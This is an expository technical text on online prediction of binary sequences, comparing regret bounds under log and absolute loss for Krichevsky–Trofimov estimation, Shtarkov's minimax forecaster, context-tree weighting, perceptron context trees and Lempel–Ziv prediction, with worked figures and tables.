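Take a single context first, so that the class consists of all constant probabilities $q$. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones occur in $n$ rounds, the best constant is $b/n$. A forecaster cannot simply announce the fraction of ones so far, because it would give the first 1 after a run of 0s a probability of zero. Laplace's remedy was to add 1 to each count. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator adds one half, and after $t$ outcomes it gives a 1 the probability

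$$\frac{\text{ones}+\frac12}{t+1}.$$

The probability that it gives to the whole sequence depends only on the two counts:

$$p(y^n)=\frac{\left[\frac12\cdot\frac32\cdots(a-\frac12)\right]\left[\frac12\cdot\frac32\cdots(b-\frac12)\right]}{n!}.$$

The best constant gives the sequence the probability $(a/n)^a(b/n)^b$. The regret is therefore $G(a)+G(b)$ plus a term that depends only on $n$, where $G(a)=a\ln a-\sum_{i=1}^a\ln(i-\frac12)$. One more zero raises $G(a)$ by

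$$(a+1)\ln(a+1)-a\ln a-\ln\!\left(a+\tfrac12\right).$$

This increase gets larger with $a$, because its derivative $\ln(1+\frac1a)-1/(a+\frac12)$ is positive. So $G$ is convex, and for a fixed $n$ the regret is largest when all outcomes are the same. The best constant then has zero loss, and the estimator's loss is

$$-\ln\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{i-\frac12}{i}\;\le\;\frac12\ln n+\ln2,$$

which is close to $\frac12\ln(\pi n)$ for large $n$. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 5.2 nats. Laplace's estimator has a regret of $\ln(n+1)$ on the same constant sequence, or 9.2 nats.

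Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, recount Jorma Rissanen's explanation of the factor 1/2. Near the best constant, the total log loss rises like $n$ times the squared distance from it, so a constant within about $1/\sqrt n$ is good enough. About $\sqrt n$ candidates cover the interval, and the logarithm of $\sqrt n$ is $\frac12\ln n$.

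### From one context to all of them

For order-$k$ rules, the forecaster keeps a separate estimator for each context and adds up the regrets. By concavity, the sum is largest when the contexts share the rounds equally, so for $n\ge2^k$ it is at most

$$2^k\left(\frac12\ln\frac{n}{2^k}+\ln2\right).$$

For a fixed window the leading term is $\frac{2^k}{2}\ln n$, or half of $\ln n$ for every free parameter. With $m$ symbols, each context has $m-1$ free probabilities and the leading term becomes

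$$\frac{m^k(m-1)}{2}\ln n,$$

the rate that Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, give for Markov sources.

For $k=3$ and 10,000 rounds, the leading term is 37 nats. The binary forecaster's actual worst-case regret is 33.1 nats, which occurs when the sequence repeats 00010111. Each of the eight contexts appears once per period and is always followed by the same bit, so the best order-3 rule has no loss. The forecaster has to learn which bit follows each context separately.

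Under absolute loss, the fixed ramp's bound for the same $k$ and $n$ is 141 expected errors. Since nats and errors are different units, one way to compare this with the 37 nats under log loss is to divide each figure by the loss of a forecaster that always announces 1/2, which is 6,931 nats or 5,000 errors. The worst-case regret under log loss is 0.5% of that forecaster's loss, and the ramp's bound under absolute loss is 2.8%. The growth rates differ more clearly. With a hundred times as many rounds, the ramp's bound rises tenfold to 1,414 errors, while the leading term under log loss rises from 37 to 55 nats.

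Lengthening the window raises the bound faster under log loss, though. Each additional outcome in the window doubles the leading term for log loss but multiplies the bound for absolute loss by only $\sqrt2$. For $k=10$ and 10,000 rounds, the fractions are 25% for log loss and 32% for absolute loss, so log loss has lost most of its advantage.

### Shtarkov's exact solution

Under log loss there is an explicit minimax forecaster for any class, which Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any strategy in the class gives it:

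$$p^*(y^n)=\frac{\max_f f(y^n)}{\sum_{x^n}\max_f f(x^n)} .$$

Shtarkov's forecaster $p^*$ has the same regret on every sequence, equal to the logarithm of the denominator. Since the probabilities of any forecaster add up to 1, a forecaster that differs from $p^*$ must give some sequence a lower probability than $p^*$ does, and its regret on that sequence is higher. Therefore, only $p^*$ achieves the minimax regret.

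Two rounds are enough to see how it differs from the estimators. The best constant for each sequence gives 00 and 11 a probability of 1 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 1/4 each, for a total of 2.5.

| Forecaster | Probability of 00 | Probability of 01 | Regret on 00 (nats) | Regret on 01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
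| Shtarkov | 2/5 | 1/10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For long sequences, the minimax regret against the constants is close to $\frac12\ln(\pi n/2)$. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator's worst-case regret is larger by $\frac12\ln2$ nats, which is half a bit. However, the estimator can be run without knowing $n$ and uses only two counters, whereas Shtarkov's forecaster requires $n$ in advance and, in general, a sum over all possible continuations before each prediction.

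For a finite class of $N$ strategies, Merhav and Feder (1998) show in *Universal Prediction* that the denominator equals $N$ times the probability of correctly guessing, from the sequence alone, which strategy generated it. The minimax regret is thus the logarithm of an effective number of distinguishable strategies. It is zero if all $N$ are identical, and close to $\ln N$ if the sequences they generate are easy to tell apart.

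Under log loss, no forecaster can improve on the leading term $\frac{2^k}{2}\ln n$ for order-$k$ rules, and regret of this size is typical as well as worst-case. *Optimal Sequential Probability Assignment for Individual Sequences* (Weinberger, Merhav and Feder, 1994) groups sequences into types by how often each of $m$ outcomes follows each state of a given $S$-state machine. For most sequences of most types, every forecaster's regret is at least about $\frac{S(m-1)}2\ln n$. Nothing similar holds for absolute loss. The forecaster "always 0" has no regret against the constants on any sequence with at least as many 0s as 1s, and these make up at least half of all sequences.

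### Why curvature matters

Square loss, $(p_t-y_t)^2$, never exceeds 1 but has the same logarithmic rate as log loss, so the rate does not depend on log loss being unbounded. Let $q_t$ be the best constant for the first $t$ outcomes, and consider a forecaster that announces $q_{t-1}$ in round $t$. Merhav and Feder compare it with an imaginary forecaster that knows each outcome in advance and announces $q_t$. The imaginary forecaster's total loss is at most that of the best constant, so the real forecaster's regret is at most the sum of the differences between their losses in each round.

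Under square loss, the best constant $q_t$ is the fraction of ones. A new outcome moves it by at most $1/t$ and changes the loss by at most $2/t$, so the changes in loss sum to at most $2(1+\ln n)$ over $n$ outcomes. Under absolute loss, the best constant jumps between 0 and 1, so on 010101… the changes in loss don't shrink. Smoothing the jump gives a regret of order $\sqrt n$.

Exponential weighting over $N$ strategies shows the same contrast. Under absolute loss, the regret bound includes an extra $\eta/8$ per round, so $\eta$ must be small. Under log loss, we can set $\eta=1$. Each strategy's weight is then the probability it gave to the past outcomes, and the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence is the average of the strategies' probabilities. This average is at least $1/N$ times the largest of them, so the regret is at most $\ln N$ for every $n$.

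The curvature of the loss function matters whenever the strategies disagree. Suppose two strategies with equal weights predict 0.2 and 0.8. The forecaster predicts 0.5 and has a square loss of 0.25, while the strategies' losses average 0.34. This gain from hedging offsets the loss the forecaster incurs while finding the better strategy. Under absolute loss, both figures are 0.5 and there is no gain. Haussler and colleagues show that under suitable smoothness conditions the minimax regret over all sets of $N$ strategies is close to $c\ln N$, where $c$ is 1 for log loss and 1/2 for square loss. For losses without the necessary curvature, including absolute loss, it is at least of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$.

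### Good probabilities can make poor predictions

On the sequence 010101…, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator has a log-loss regret of only 4.8 nats against the constants over 10,000 rounds. Always predicting the outcome it makes more likely gives the majority rule, which makes about 2,500 more errors than the best constant. So small regret under log loss does not imply small regret in errors on an individual sequence.

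The best achievable losses are more closely related. A sequence's finite-state predictability $\pi$ and its compressibility $\rho$ satisfy $h^{-1}(\rho)\le\pi\le\rho/2$, where $h$ is the binary entropy function. Feder and colleagues derive both bounds from the shape of $h$. If the rarer outcome makes up a fraction $a$ of the rounds in a machine state, the best prediction there errs at rate $a$, and the best probability has a loss of $h(a)$ bits per round. Since $h$ is concave and $h(a)$ equals $2a$ at 0 and 1/2, it is greater than $2a$ in between. The loss in bits is therefore at least twice the error rate in every state, which gives the upper bound on $\pi$. Concavity also means that the average of $h(a)$ over the states is at most $h$ of the average $a$, which gives the lower bound.

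The even process with fair coins reaches the upper end because $a$ is 0 or 1/2 in each of its states, and the curve and the line meet at those two values. Independent tosses of a biased coin reach the lower end because $a$ is the same in every state.

A compressor could also record only where the best predictor errs. If it treats those errors as independent, it uses $h(\pi)$ bits per outcome, which equals $\rho$ only at the lower end. For the even process with fair coins, it would use 0.92 bits instead of 0.67, because it doesn't use the fact that all the errors fall in the even state.

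### When the data come from a Markov chain

Suppose the outcomes come from an order-$k$ Markov chain that produces a 1 after context $c$ with probability $p_c$. Then the rule $f^*$ that predicts the likelier outcome after each context is the best possible strategy, even for someone who knows the chain. This fixed rule is therefore a natural benchmark for expected regret, in place of the best rule in hindsight.

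The unsmoothed majority rule works well in this setting. Let $\gamma=|p_c-\frac12|$. Each wrong choice in context $c$ costs $2\gamma$ errors on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality the majority after $t$ visits is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2t}$. The expected regret in the context, over any number of visits, is therefore at most

$$2\gamma\sum_{t=0}^\infty e^{-2\gamma^2t}=\frac{2\gamma}{1-e^{-2\gamma^2}}\approx\frac1\gamma .$$

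This bound becomes useless as $p_c$ approaches 1/2, although each wrong choice then adds very little regret. For a context with $n_c$ visits, the hardest value of $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, and at that value the regret is again of order $\sqrt{n_c}$.

The table compares two forecasters for $k=3$ on a chain in which the likelier outcome has probability 0.7 after every context.

| Forecaster | Chain, 10,000 rounds | Chain, 1,000,000 rounds | Worst sequence, 10,000 rounds |
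|---|---|---|---|
| Majority outcome in each context | at most 42 | at most 42 | at least about 2,500 |
| Exponential weights with $\eta$ tuned to $n$ | about 83 | about 830 | at most 167 |

Exponential weights has low worst-case regret, but it cannot take advantage of an easy sequence. Its $\eta$ is so small that it still spreads its weight across predictions for about $\sqrt n$ rounds after the counts have made the best one clear.

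Koolen and colleagues show that a forecaster can have both kinds of guarantee. They use Squint, a method related to exponential weights that adjusts its own learning rate. Let $R$ be its regret against $f^*$, and let $V$ be the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between its loss and that of $f^*$. Then

$$R\le\sqrt{VK}+K,$$

where $K$ is of order $2^k+\ln\ln n$ for the class of order-$k$ rules. Since $V$ is at most $n$, the regret on any sequence is at most of order $\sqrt{nK}$, which is essentially the usual worst-case rate.

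On a Markov chain, $V$ is much smaller. Where a rule disagrees with $f^*$, the difference between their losses is $+1$ or $-1$, so its square is 1, while its average is $2|p_c-\frac12|$. The square is therefore at most $B$ times the average difference, with

$$B=\frac{1}{2\min_c|p_c-\frac12|} .$$

This is a case of the Bernstein condition, which bounds the variability of a strategy's excess loss in terms of its average. It implies $\mathbb E V\le B\,\mathbb E R$. Substituting this into Squint's bound gives $\mathbb E R\le\sqrt{BK\,\mathbb E R}+K$, and hence

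$$\mathbb E R\le(B+2)K .$$

The bound now depends on $n$ only through the $\ln\ln n$ in $K$. For the chain in the table, $B=2.5$. If one context had $p_c=0.501$, $B$ would be 500, and over 10,000 rounds the worst-case bound would be more useful. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, because $B$ depends on the most balanced context even if that context rarely occurs.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

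An expected regret can hide rare but very bad runs. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, published in February 2026, study this for any random source $P$ and a forecaster that makes the best predictions for a model $Q$ of that source. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ over the whole sequence, which is the model's expected excess log loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret per round, compared with a forecaster that knows $P$, is below

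$$2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n\delta}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

On random data, good probabilities lead to good predictions. For an order-$k$ chain, $D$ grows like $\ln n$ for a suitable $Q$, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/(n\delta)}$.

Frey and colleagues also prove that the factor $1/\sqrt\delta$ is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their counterexample, with probability $\delta$ the first outcome is 0 and all later outcomes are 2. Otherwise, the outcomes are independent and usually 1. The model $Q$ treats the outcomes as independent in both cases, so with probability $\delta$ the forecaster predicts 1 forever and is wrong in every round after the first. A forecaster that counted what followed each context would learn the pattern after a few rounds.

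For Markov chains of known order, much better bounds are available. With $k=3$, 10,000 rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster as $Q$, $D$ is at most 33.1 nats and the theorem allows an excess error rate of 57%, which guarantees nothing. On every sequence, the fixed ramp's expected number of errors is at most 141 more than that of any order-3 rule, and with probability at least 95% its coin tosses add no more than 123. Its excess error rate is then at most 2.7%, and this bound depends on $\delta$ only through $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. Frey and colleagues leave open which assumptions would give a logarithmic dependence on $\delta$ in their setting. The 2016 theorem of Koolen and colleagues already gives one for order-$k$ chains. When no $p_c$ is close to 1/2, it bounds Squint's regret by a multiple of $K+\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. The newer theorem is more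 useful for sources that no small class of rules can describe.

Frey and colleagues also simulated a two-state chain of order 3, with 4,000 runs. Their model $Q$ was a uniform mixture of all such chains. The average regret per round came close to zero on long sequences, while the upper quantiles approached zero more slowly. They approximated the mixture by random sampling, which took between a few seconds and a few minutes per prediction. For this mixture, however, the exact probability is Laplace's estimate in the current context, so the best prediction is the outcome that has followed that context more often. The simulation therefore tests the majority rule from the table above and could have been run with just two counters per context.

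## When the right window length is unknown

A longer window never raises the loss of the best rule, because an order-$(k+1)$ rule can ignore its oldest outcome. But each outcome added to the window multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt2$ under absolute loss and roughly doubles it under log loss. The best window length minimizes the sum of the best rule's loss and the regret bound, so it depends on the sequence and the sequence's length.

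For example, on the even process with $p=2/3$, the best order-$k$ rule errs at the rate $\frac14+\frac14 3^{-\lceil k/2\rceil}$, and the fixed ramp adds at most $\frac12\sqrt{2^kn}$ errors.

| $k$ | Errors of the best rule, 10,000 rounds | Ramp: errors at most, 10,000 rounds | Ramp: errors at most, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,333 | 3,404 | 334,040 |
| 3 | 2,778 | 2,919 | 279,192 |
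| 5 | 2,593 | 2,875 | 262,088 |
| 7 | 2,531 | 3,097 | 258,743 |
| 9 | 2,510 | 3,642 | 262,343 |

A window of five outcomes gives the best guarantee for 10,000 rounds, and a window of seven does for a million. A forecaster that knows nothing about the source cannot work out the best window length in advance.

### Prior weights over orders

Under log loss the remedy is almost free. Run one forecaster for each order $k=0,1,2,\dots$, with a Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator in every context, and let $p_k(y^n)$ be the probability that the order-$k$ forecaster gives to the whole sequence. Choose prior weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and use the mixture

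$$p(y^n)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y^n).$$

The mixture's loss exceeds that of the order-$k$ forecaster by at most $\ln(1/w_k)$, for every $k$ at once, by the same argument that gave $\ln N$ for $N$ equally weighted strategies. With the weights $w_k=1/((k+1)(k+2))$, which add up to 1, the excess for $k=10$ is at most $\ln132$, or 4.9 nats, however long the sequence is. The order-10 forecaster's own regret over 10,000 rounds can be as high as about 1,877 nats, so not knowing the order adds little to the regret from learning the probabilities.

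Absolute loss is less forgiving. One could put the rules of all orders into a single list and run exponential weights on it, but the learning rate $\eta$ that suits order $k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{2^k/n}$, and no single value is right for both short and long windows. Two layers avoid the problem. The lower layer runs a separate ramp for each order from 0 to $K$, each with its own width. The upper layer treats these $K+1$ ramps as strategies and combines them by exponential weights. The regret against the best order-$k$ rule is then at most

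$$\frac12\sqrt{2^kn}+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln(K+1)}.$$

Windows of $\log_2 n$ outcomes or more are not worth including, since no forecaster has vanishing regret per round against them. For 10,000 rounds, that leaves window lengths 0 to 13, and the second term of the bound is 115 errors. This term more than doubles the bound for $k=1$, from 71 to 186, but raises it by only about 7% for $k=10$, from 1,600 to 1,715. On the even process, the guarantee is 2,990 errors, compared with 2,875 for a forecaster given the window length of five in advance.

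### Context-tree weighting

A mixture over orders still uses the same window length in every context. Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2009) point out in *Individual Sequence Prediction Using Memory-Efficient Context Trees* that in English text the letter q is almost always followed by u, so looking further back is pointless there, while other letters are much weaker predictors of what comes next. Full windows also require many parameters. Kontoyiannis (2023) notes in *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* that a fifth-order chain on a four-letter alphabet already has over three thousand.

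Context trees allow a different window length in each context, but there are many of them. A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a pair of trees of depth at most $D-1$, so the number of such trees, $T_D$, satisfies $T_D=1+T_{D-1}^2$ with $T_0=1$. For $D=10$ there are about $10^{181}$ trees. In *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) found a way to average over all of them without listing any. They call it a "double mixture" because it averages over both the trees and the probabilities in their leaves. For binary outcomes it works as follows.

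1. Every string $s$ of at most $D$ outcomes is a node, with the empty string at the root. The node keeps two counters, for the 0s and the 1s that have so far followed $s$.
2. Each node has an estimate $P_e(s)$, which is the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives to the outcomes that followed $s$.
3. At depth $D$, set $P_w(s)=P_e(s)$. At every other node, working up towards the root, set
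$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12P_e(s)+\tfrac12P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s),$$
where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that reach one outcome further back.
4. The value at the root is the forecaster's probability for the whole sequence. To forecast the next outcome, the forecaster calculates how much the root value would shrink if that outcome were a 1. The ratio of the new value to the old one is the probability of a 1.

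The first term in the recursion corresponds to stopping at $s$ and the second to looking further back. Multiplying everything out gives one term for each tree. A tree with $L$ contexts splits at $L-1$ nodes, and each split contributes a factor of 1/2. So does each leaf above the maximum depth, because there the tree could have split and did not. If $L_D$ of the contexts have the full length $D$, the prior weight of the tree is therefore

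$$2^{-(2L-1-L_D)}.$$

The weights can shift within a few outcomes. For example, with $D=1$ and the outcomes 10101010, preceded by a 0, the root's counts are four 0s and four 1s, which give an estimate of 0.00107. Context 0 has always been followed by 1, and context 1 by 0, so each has an estimate of 0.273, and their product is 0.0748. The second term therefore makes up 98.6% of the root's value. The forecaster's probability that the next outcome is 1 is now 0.894, close to the 0.9 of an order-1 forecaster and far from the 0.5 of an order-0 forecaster.

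A new outcome changes the counters only on the path from the root to the current context, so the forecaster updates $D+1$ nodes per round, or 11 for $D=10$. It doesn't need to store nodes that the sequence has never visited. Willems and colleagues find that computation and storage both grow linearly with the sequence length. Willems later removed the depth limit, using a tree with at most $2n-1$ records, according to the summary on data-compression.info.

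The regret bound follows from the same argument as for the mixture over orders. The root value is at least the prior weight of any tree times the probability that this tree's estimators give to the sequence. For $n\ge eL$, the regret against every choice of probabilities on a tree with $L$ contexts is at most

$$L\left(\frac12\ln\frac nL+\ln2\right)+(2L-1-L_D)\ln2 .$$

Kontoyiannis proves this for every sequence and for any alphabet size $m$, where the leading term becomes $\frac{L(m-1)}2\ln n$. The first part of the bound accounts for learning the probabilities, and the second for not knowing the tree. Willems and colleagues add a third part for rounding in an actual code. A theorem of Rissanen implies that no forecaster can do substantially better, even on average over random sequences generated by such a tree, except for a small fraction of the tree's possible probability values.

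The regret bound differs from tree to tree and holds for all trees at once, so the forecaster's loss is at most the minimum, over all trees, of the tree's loss plus its regret bound. This is more useful than a bound against the best-fitting tree alone. In hindsight the full tree of depth $D$ always fits at least as well as any other, so that bound would be the one for $2^D$ contexts.

### One long context

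Suppose that each outcome is a 1 with probability 0.9, except that a 0 always follows ten 1s in a row. Predicting this source well takes a window of ten outcomes, but only one of the 1,024 full-length contexts, ten 1s, changes the prediction. The smallest tree that contains this context, which also suits the even process, has 11 contexts: 0, 01, 011 and so on, up to ten 1s.

Over 10,000 rounds the right probabilities on this tree lose about 3,086 nats. The table compares other choices with that figure.

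| Forecaster | Extra loss of its best rule (nats) | Regret at most (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1,067 | 5 | 1,072 |
| Window of 4 | 981 | 63 | 1,044 |
| Window of 9 | 559 | 1,116 | 1,674 |
| Window of 10 | 0 | 1,877 | 1,877 |
| Context-tree weighting, $D=10$ | 0 | 58 | 58 |

No fixed window has a regret bound below 1,044 nats, so a mixture over orders cannot have one either. Context-tree weighting has a bound of 58 nats, of which 45 come from estimating 11 probabilities and 13 from finding the tree's shape. If all 1,024 contexts mattered, its bound would be 2,586 nats, 709 more than that of a forecaster that used the full window from the start.

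The recursion also works when the loss is the number of errors. Replace the estimate at each node by

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{-\eta N(s,0)}+e^{-\eta N(s,1)}\right),$$

where $N(s,0)$ and $N(s,1)$ are the two counters. The root value is then the total weight of all deterministic rules on all trees, and the forecast is the share of that weight that belongs to rules predicting 1. A rule on a tree with $L$ contexts starts with the tree's prior weight times $2^{-L}$, so with $\eta$ tuned to $L$ the regret is at most

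$$\sqrt{\frac n2\,(3L-1-L_D)\ln2}\;\le\;1.02\sqrt{Ln}.$$

In the example, this is 322 errors. The best rule on the 11 contexts makes about 949 errors, so the guarantee is at most about 1,271. That is still better than ignoring the past and predicting "always 1", which makes about 1,457. The ramp for a full window of ten adds up to 1,600 errors, so it does not guarantee any improvement over "always 1".

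The order $\sqrt{Ln}$ is also the best possible for $L\le n$. The largest full window with at most $L$ contexts has more than $L/2$, so the fair-coin argument gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{Ln}/20$ on the regret. Allowing any tree shape therefore raises the minimax regret by at most a constant factor over a fixed window with the same number of contexts.

### A tree that grows only after mistakes

Context-tree weighting keeps adding nodes even while its predictions are right. Dekel and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and adapted the perceptron, a classic algorithm for learning a linear classifier. Outcomes are now $+1$ and $-1$. The forecaster stores a number $g(s)$ for some contexts $s$, treats all others as 0, and predicts the sign of

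$$\sum_{i\ge0}e^{-\alpha i}\,g(\text{last } i\text{ outcomes}).$$

The parameter $\alpha>0$ reduces the influence of long contexts. The forecaster updates its stored numbers only after a mistake. When it mispredicts $y_t$, it adds $e^{-\alpha i}y_t$ to the number stored for the sequence of the last $i$ outcomes, for every $i$ up to a depth limit. At the $M$-th mistake, this limit is $\lfloor\beta\log_2M\rfloor$, where $\beta=(\ln2)/(2\alpha)$.

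With $\alpha=\frac12\ln2$, $\beta=1$ and the tree never has more nodes than the forecaster has made mistakes. To see this, let $d$ be the current depth limit. At most $2^d-1$ contexts are shorter than $d$. Those of length $d$ were added one at a time, starting at mistake number $2^d$, so there are at most $M-2^d+1$ of them. The total is therefore at most $M$.

The competitor is a context tree with a real number $\tau$ in each context, whose sign is the prediction and whose size expresses confidence. Its charge is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-y_t\tau\}$, which is zero only if the sign is right and $|\tau|$ is at least 1. Let $H$ be the competitor's total hinge loss. Written in the forecaster's own form, the competitor is also a list of numbers $g^*(s)$, and $U^2$ is the sum of their squares. The number of mistakes then satisfies

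$$M\le H+9R^2U^2+3RU\sqrt H,\qquad R^2=\frac1{1-e^{-2\alpha}} .$$

The length $n$ does not appear in the bound. Without the depth limit, $U$ replaces $3U$, so the limit increases the constant term by a factor of at most 9. Dekel and colleagues also allow the competitor to change over time, and the bound then includes the total distance it moves.

On the sequence $-1,+1,-1,+1,\dots$, the forecaster with $\alpha=\frac12\ln2$ makes four mistakes, stores four contexts and never changes again. On the same sequence, the Lempel–Ziv forecaster described below keeps growing its tree, which reaches about 200 contexts after 10,000 rounds.

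However, a context's contribution to $U^2$ grows exponentially with its length $k$. It is about $e^{2\alpha k}$, or $2^k$ when $\alpha=\frac12\ln2$. A smaller $\alpha$ helps if $k$ is known. When some tree with $r$ contexts of length at most $k$ predicts the sequence perfectly, the best choice of $\alpha$ in the version without a depth limit keeps the number of mistakes below about $e\,r(k+1)$. For 11 contexts of length up to ten, this bound is about 329, while a perceptron on the full window can make 1,024 mistakes.

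Nor are these regret bounds. The forecaster is deterministic, so some sequence makes it err in every round, and the bound survives only because the hinge loss of every competitor is then about $n$ as well. Dekel and colleagues say that their bounds can be compared with regret bounds only if some tree predicts the sequence without error. (If the competitor announces a number between $-1$ and $1$ and randomizes accordingly, its hinge loss is exactly twice its expected number of errors. Applying a standard method for convex losses to this case leads back to a ramp of the kind that Feder and colleagues use.)

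An earlier version, Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, in *The Power of Selective Memory* (2004), has no parameters to set. It leaves the tree alone in any round where its own hinge loss is at most 1/2. Its depth never exceeds

$$9+2\log_2\!\left(2U+\sqrt{Q/2}+1\right),$$

where $Q$ is the sum of the competitor's squared hinge losses. If $Q$ stays bounded, so does the memory, however long the sequence. The competitor may even be deeper than the forecaster's own tree, since the forecaster is allowed to be less confident.

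### Windows that lengthen with the sequence

All bounds so far compare the forecaster with strategies up to some complexity. A different goal is to match strategies of every finite window length in the limit, which a forecaster cannot do if its own window stops growing.

Feder and colleagues cut the sequence into segments and run the order-$k$ ramp with fresh counters in the $k$-th segment. That segment has length $a_k2^k$, where $a_k$ grows without limit, so its $2^k$ contexts have $a_k$ visits each on average. The excess error rate within the segment is then of order $1/\sqrt{a_k}$, which tends to zero. For any fixed order $j$, the forecaster's window is longer than $j$ in every segment after the $j$-th, so its benchmark there is at least as good as the order-$j$ benchmark. The first $j$ segments contain a fixed number of rounds, so their effect on the overall error rate tends to zero as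 $n$ grows.

By the end of the $k$-th segment, at least $a_k2^k$ rounds have passed, so $k$ is below $\log_2n$. A faster schedule would have to keep $a_k$ bounded. On fair coin flips, the best rule in hindsight would then keep a fixed advantage, as it does for any window of $\log_2n$ outcomes or more, so the order can grow no faster than $\log n$.

The sequence $a_k$ may grow more slowly than $4^k$. With $a_k=4^k$, the order is about $\frac13\log_2n$ and the excess over the current window falls like $n^{-1/3}$. With $a_k=k$, the order is almost $\log_2n$, but the excess falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Slower growth therefore reaches long windows sooner but predicts less reliably with each one. The choice makes little difference to the guarantee against finite-state machines, because comparing machines with windows adds $\sqrt{(\ln S)/(2(k+1))}$ to the excess. With $k$ below $\log_2n$,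 this term never falls faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

### The Lempel–Ziv forecaster

Lempel–Ziv parsing (the 1978 version, known as LZ78) lengthens the contexts without a schedule. It cuts the sequence into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not already a phrase. The string 001010100 becomes 0, 01, 010, 1, 00. (Feder and colleagues use the same string as their example but give 0100 as the fifth phrase, which would require the longer string 00101010100.)

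The context of an outcome is the part of the current phrase that comes before it. It is empty at the start of a phrase and grows by one outcome per round until the phrase ends. Each context has its own two counters, one for each possible outcome. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count plus 1, divided by the total of both counts plus 2. The forecaster passes this estimate through the ramp to predict with few errors.

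| Round | Outcome | Context | Earlier 0s and 1s there | Estimated probability of the outcome | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | empty | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | empty | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | empty | 2, 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 2/3 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0 | 01 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | empty | 3, 0 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | empty | 3, 1 | 2/3 | 0.09 |
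| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected number of errors is 4.0. Nine rounds are far too few for the method to be of benefit, but the table shows how predictions in a context start with no information and soon give one outcome a high probability, sometimes on too little evidence.

Multiplying the estimates within each phrase gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, because phrase $j$ can be any of $j+1$ strings and the estimates give each string the same probability. After $c$ complete phrases, the whole sequence has probability $1/(c+1)!$, so the log loss is $\ln\,(c+1)!$, or roughly $c\ln c$. The loss depends only on the number of phrases in the sequence.

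For the number of errors, Feder and colleagues compare the forecaster with a fixed order $k$. In each phrase the first $k$ outcomes have contexts shorter than $k$, and these rounds add at most $kc/2$ errors. From then on the context includes the last $k$ outcomes, so the best prediction in each context does at least as well as the order-$k$ rule. Learning those predictions with at most $c$ ramps adds another $\sqrt{c(n+c)}+c/2$. The excess error rate is therefore at most

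$$\sqrt{\frac cn\left(1+\frac cn\right)}+\frac{(k+1)c}{2n}.$$

The phrases are all different, and the number of short strings is limited, so $c$ is $O(n/\log n)$. The excess per round is therefore $O(1/\sqrt{\log n})$ for any fixed order.

The bound shrinks very slowly when a sequence has many phrases. A sequence of 8,194 outcomes can contain 1,022 phrases, one for every string of length up to nine. For such a sequence the bound is 0.44 for $k=0$ and about 0.5 for $k=1$, no better than tossing a coin. With as many phrases as possible, the bound takes more than $10^{35}$ rounds to fall below 0.1. As Feder and colleagues explain, the forecaster effectively has $n/\log n$ contexts, so it behaves like a window of length $\log_2(n/\log n)$, which is close to the longest that any schedule permits. Sequences with few phrases are much easier, such as the alternating sequence, which has about 200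 phrases in 10,000 rounds.

The same algorithm appeared independently as a method for fetching pages into a computer's cache before a program uses them. That analysis assumed a random source with finitely many states, whereas the bound above holds for every sequence.

### Lempel–Ziv probabilities against finite-state predictors

Under log loss, the choice of estimator in each context hardly matters in the long run. Sagan and Weissman allow any prior over the probabilities in a context, provided the prior's density stays above some positive constant. This covers both the add-one estimate in the table and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. With any such prior, the loss per round approaches $(c\log c)/n$ uniformly over all sequences, and in the limit it is at most the loss of the best finite-state predictor.

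The Lempel–Ziv forecaster's loss can also be much smaller than that of any finite-state predictor. Sagan and Weissman construct sequences in which every phrase repeats the previous one and adds a fresh coin flip, such as 1, 10, 100, 1001. The $j$-th phrase has length $j$, so 10,000 outcomes contain only about 140 phrases, and the forecaster loses about 800 bits in total. Its loss per outcome tends to zero, while every finite-state predictor eventually loses a full bit per outcome because the string it would have to remember keeps getting longer.

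*The LZ78 Source* (2025) studies the wider family of sequences in which every node of the Lempel–Ziv tree has its own coin, with a bias drawn at random from a prior. If the prior allows all biases, the forecaster's loss per outcome approaches the average entropy of the coins, which is 0.72 bits when the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fixed window eventually loses about one bit per outcome in that case, because it pools rounds from more and more nodes, whose biases average one half.

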